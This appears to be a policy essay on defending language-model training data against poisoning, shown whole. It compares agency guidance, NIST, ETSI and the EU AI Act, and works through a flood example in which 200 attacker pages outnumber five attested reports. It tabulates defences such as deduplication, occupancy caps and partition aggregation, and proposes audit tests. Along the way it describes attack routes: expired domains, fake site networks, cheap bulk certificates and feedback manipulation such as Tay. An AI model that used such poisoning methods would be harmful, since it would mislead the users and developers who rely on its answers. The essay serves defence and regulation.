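- **Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit**, such as Wikipedia. Developers should use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.
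- **Web crawls.** No curator has checked the pages and there is no original version to hash. The agencies advise developers to rely on consensus, because judgements about which domains to trust are "ad-hoc and insufficient". For example, a developer could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites.

The advice on crawls is nearly the opposite of the proposal. In the flood example, a rule that accepted only figures found on at least ten websites would drop A, which three sources report, and keep B. The agencies reason that an attacker would have to poison many websites, but that is much less of an obstacle for someone who can open new sites than for someone who has to break into existing ones. Their objection to trusting domains is still a fair warning to any developer who draws up a list of attested publishers without clear criteria.

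The agencies also describe filtering web-scale data as a best-effort task for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods. They advise organisations that can't check crawled data to avoid it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Publisher registries and signed pages could become part of that infrastructure.

### Two technical documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it describes as voluntary guidance. The taxonomy lists provenance and integrity attestation among the ways to protect a dataset, including one that a developer has already cleaned. NIST warns that finding poisoned items in a large corpus may be very difficult, and cites an impossibility result for attacks on a whole group of similar inputs.

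ETSI's European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) separates what developers "shall" do from what they "should" do. Developers shall document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. They should record at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of collection. ETSI explains that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. These records let them check whether a reported attack reached their datasets.

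The standard also requires developers to check and clean their data, and again when they revise a model in response to user feedback. It has no provision on weighting sources. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, and Wired-Gov reports that the UK will update its own code of practice to match. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### The EU AI Act

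The AI Act is binding, but its rules on data quality apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions or medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text of Article 10, which requires the data governance of these systems' providers to cover the data's origin and how they collected it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose.

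Article 15(5), as enacted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article leaves the choice of measures to providers.

Neither article applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators blame late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. Once the EU publishes those standards in its Official Journal,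 providers who follow them will be presumed to comply, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A rule on weighting could therefore enter European practice through a standard, without a new law.

A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk by answering questions about floods. Developers of general-purpose models have had different duties since August 2025, according to Legal 500. They must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. An outsider can't tell from the published summaries which websites a developer crawled, let alone how it weighted them.

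Article 10 could place conflicting demands on a provider. At least two of the five attested flood reports are wrong, so "free of errors" might seem to require choosing which account to keep. But the article also calls for providers to state what their data are supposed to represent. A provider could say the data represent what accountable bodies reported, and on that reading all five reports are accurate data even though they disagree. Discounting unattested pages, however, may leave data that are no longer sufficiently representative.

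None of these documents has a rule for credible sources that contradict one another. The closest are the agencies' advice on consensus and their suggestion to cross-check facts. RAND's signals for scoring sources are closer to weighting, but RAND mostly covers documents that a model retrieves while answering, and it draws heavily on companies that sell data tools.

### The argument, premise by premise

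Supporters of a requirement can argue as follows:

1. Attackers can write to the training data.
2. Inspecting content can't reliably tell a false claim from a true one.
3. Large numbers of sources are cheap to fake.
4. Therefore, a source's influence must depend on something costly to fake.

The expired-domain attack and the Pravda items in Common Crawl support the first premise. NIST gives older examples for user feedback. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from new input after release. It is less certain how much hostile text survives a language model developer's filters.

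Experiments support the second premise for new claims in ordinary prose. The screening in Karunanidhi's test let such claims through. The premise is too strong for claims that someone has already investigated, because the best model in the SWARM study identified many known propaganda narratives from their text.

The third premise rests on Douceur's proof and on cases such as the Pravda network. If a domain costs $10 a year, 200 domains cost $2,000 a year.

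The argument also needs two premises that the list leaves out. The first is that repeating a claim gives it more influence over the trained model, which the experiments on contested facts support well. The second is that attestation is costly to fake. This is the weakest point, because the criminals behind the fake Teams installers obtained certificates in bulk. If a certificate costs little more than a domain, moving from domains to certificates only slightly raises the price of an attack.

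Even if all five premises hold, they establish only a need for "something costly to fake", which doesn't have to be a signature or institutional backing. A page's presence in a protected archive from before the dispute began is also hard to fake, and its author needs no certificate. A developer could also leave contested recent events out of training and have the model look them up when a user asks, but the developer would then have to decide which sources the retrieval system should trust.

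### From useful to required

Not every useful measure should be required of every developer. A requirement needs evidence that the harm is serious, that the measure reduces it, that developers can comply, and that no less burdensome measure would work as well.

The chatbot audits don't show that any commercial model learned a planted story in training. Waiting for such a case would be a poor policy, since outsiders can rarely inspect the data, but the lack of one weakens the claim that the problem is urgent. Nobody has tested the proposed weights by training a language model on contradictory sources with and without them. Still, the calculations support an occupancy cap, and the experiments that varied the share of false text are consistent with them, which is enough to justify a trial.

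Compliance is the harder problem. Few web pages carry signatures, so the rule would seldom work as intended. A legal duty would also make every model give less weight to whistleblowers and small publishers at once, whereas a voluntary practice lets developers make different mistakes.

The case for a requirement is stronger in a narrow field with well-established institutions. A developer of a medical model could reasonably make weighting by provenance an internal requirement for drug doses, where many attested sources exist and a planted figure could injure someone. Buyers can also impose conditions by contract. The agencies already urge organisations to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data.

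### What the alternatives would do

The next table shows the effect of several controls on the flood example, calculated from the weighted frequencies of the two figures. It covers the case where the attacker has reworded each of the 200 pages. The attested sources alone would give B a probability of 40%.

| Control | Effect on the data | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 205 items count equally | 98.5% |
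| Removing exact duplicates | The reworded pages all remain | 98.5% |
| Merging near duplicates | The 200 pages become one, if the program recognises them all | 50% |
| Requiring ten websites to agree | A disappears | 100% |
| Checking against a reference that gives A | Every report of B disappears, including the two attested ones | 0% |
| Checking against a reference that doesn't cover the flood | Nothing changes | 98.5% |
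| Repeating each attested report 200 times | The attested reports outnumber the pages | 50% |
| Occupancy cap of one tenth | The pages share a total weight of 0.5 | 45.5% |

Merging near duplicates has nearly the same effect as the cap without using provenance. It takes little compute and many pipelines already do it, so a developer should try it first. It fails when the attacker varies the wording enough, and it can also merge accounts from honest witnesses who happened to write similar sentences.

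Fact-checking against a curated reference works best where people have already settled the facts. The reference is in effect an attested source with unlimited weight, so its mistakes pass straight into the model. Fact-checking this way also removes the disagreement the proposal is meant to preserve.

Another official suggestion, from the NSA, is to add clean data, including small variations of existing items, so that the model "forgets" the poison, provided there is little of it. Repeating the attested reports is a version of this. For the flood, repeating each attested report 200 times has the same effect on the final probabilities as giving each page a weight of 0.005, but the developer still needs provenance to know which reports to repeat. The experiments suggest that extra clean text would help very little against hidden triggers.

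Some defences have mathematical guarantees. One that NIST describes, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into separate subsets, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. One poisoned item can affect only one model, but 200 poisoned pages scattered at random over 100 subsets would reach about 87 of the subsets. A developer who knew that one person controlled all 200 pages could put them in a single subset, so a record of who controls each source would strengthen this defence too. Training 100 language models would be very expensive in any case.

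Testing the finished model avoids discounting honest pages in advance. Standard tests can reveal poisoning that damages a model's general performance, but an attack on one fact barely changes the scores, so the tester has to ask about the flood and know what a good answer looks like. Once someone finds a false answer, a method called poison forensics can trace it to the training items responsible. The developer can then remove them and retrain or correct the model, although Tian and Rizoiu found that correction worked poorly when the original training had left out the truth.

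### Record, verify or weight

"Requiring provenance" could mean three different duties, and an auditor would test each in a different way.

ETSI has begun to set out a duty to **record** provenance. To test compliance, an auditor would first get the Merkle root of the training data from the developer, then choose items at random and check each one's source, collection date and processing history against the raw crawl. If 3,000 sampled items all have complete records, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all items have incomplete records. The auditor could also supply a list of web addresses and ask which models had trained on them, since a developer would have to answer that question after an attack. These tests wouldn't prove that the developer trained on no other data.

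A duty to **verify** would mean checking every signature or registry entry that exists and treating all other items as unattested. Publishers wouldn't have to sign anything. An auditor could run prepared pages through the pipeline and compare the labels with the correct ones:

- A page that someone changed after signing should fail.
- A page signed with a stolen key should fail once the authority has revoked the certificate.
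- A page whose signature identifies only the software should count as unattested.
- Two hundred correctly signed pages from companies with one owner should count as one source.

The auditor should include genuine pages too, because a pipeline that rejected everything would pass the first three tests. The last test is the hardest to apply outside a prepared example, since company records don't always list the real owner.

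A duty to **weight** would need two kinds of test. For a sample of disputed claims, the auditor could recalculate the weights from the labels and check that the training program used them. That would confirm that the developer followed its own rule, but not that the rule works. To test the effect, the auditor could add 0, 200 or 20,000 planted pages to the pipeline's input and train a small model on each output. If the cap works, the models' answers should barely change between 200 and 20,000 pages. But small models may not predict how the full one behaves, and no standard specifies the right cap or how much change is acceptable.

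The auditor would also have to repeat the work, because every new crawl changes the weights. ETSI (2026) has published a method for automated, continuing assessment of AI systems on the grounds that a single audit is no longer enough for systems that developers keep retraining.

Recording and verification are therefore much easier to require than weighting. Regulators who want to go further could set a limit on the result and leave the method to the developer, as Article 15(5) does for poisoning in general. For example, they could require that no single operator be able to shift a model's answer to a disputed question by more than a set amount just by publishing more pages. A developer could meet that limit by ignoring all unattested text, so regulators would also need to test whether the model still learns true facts that appear only on unattested pages.
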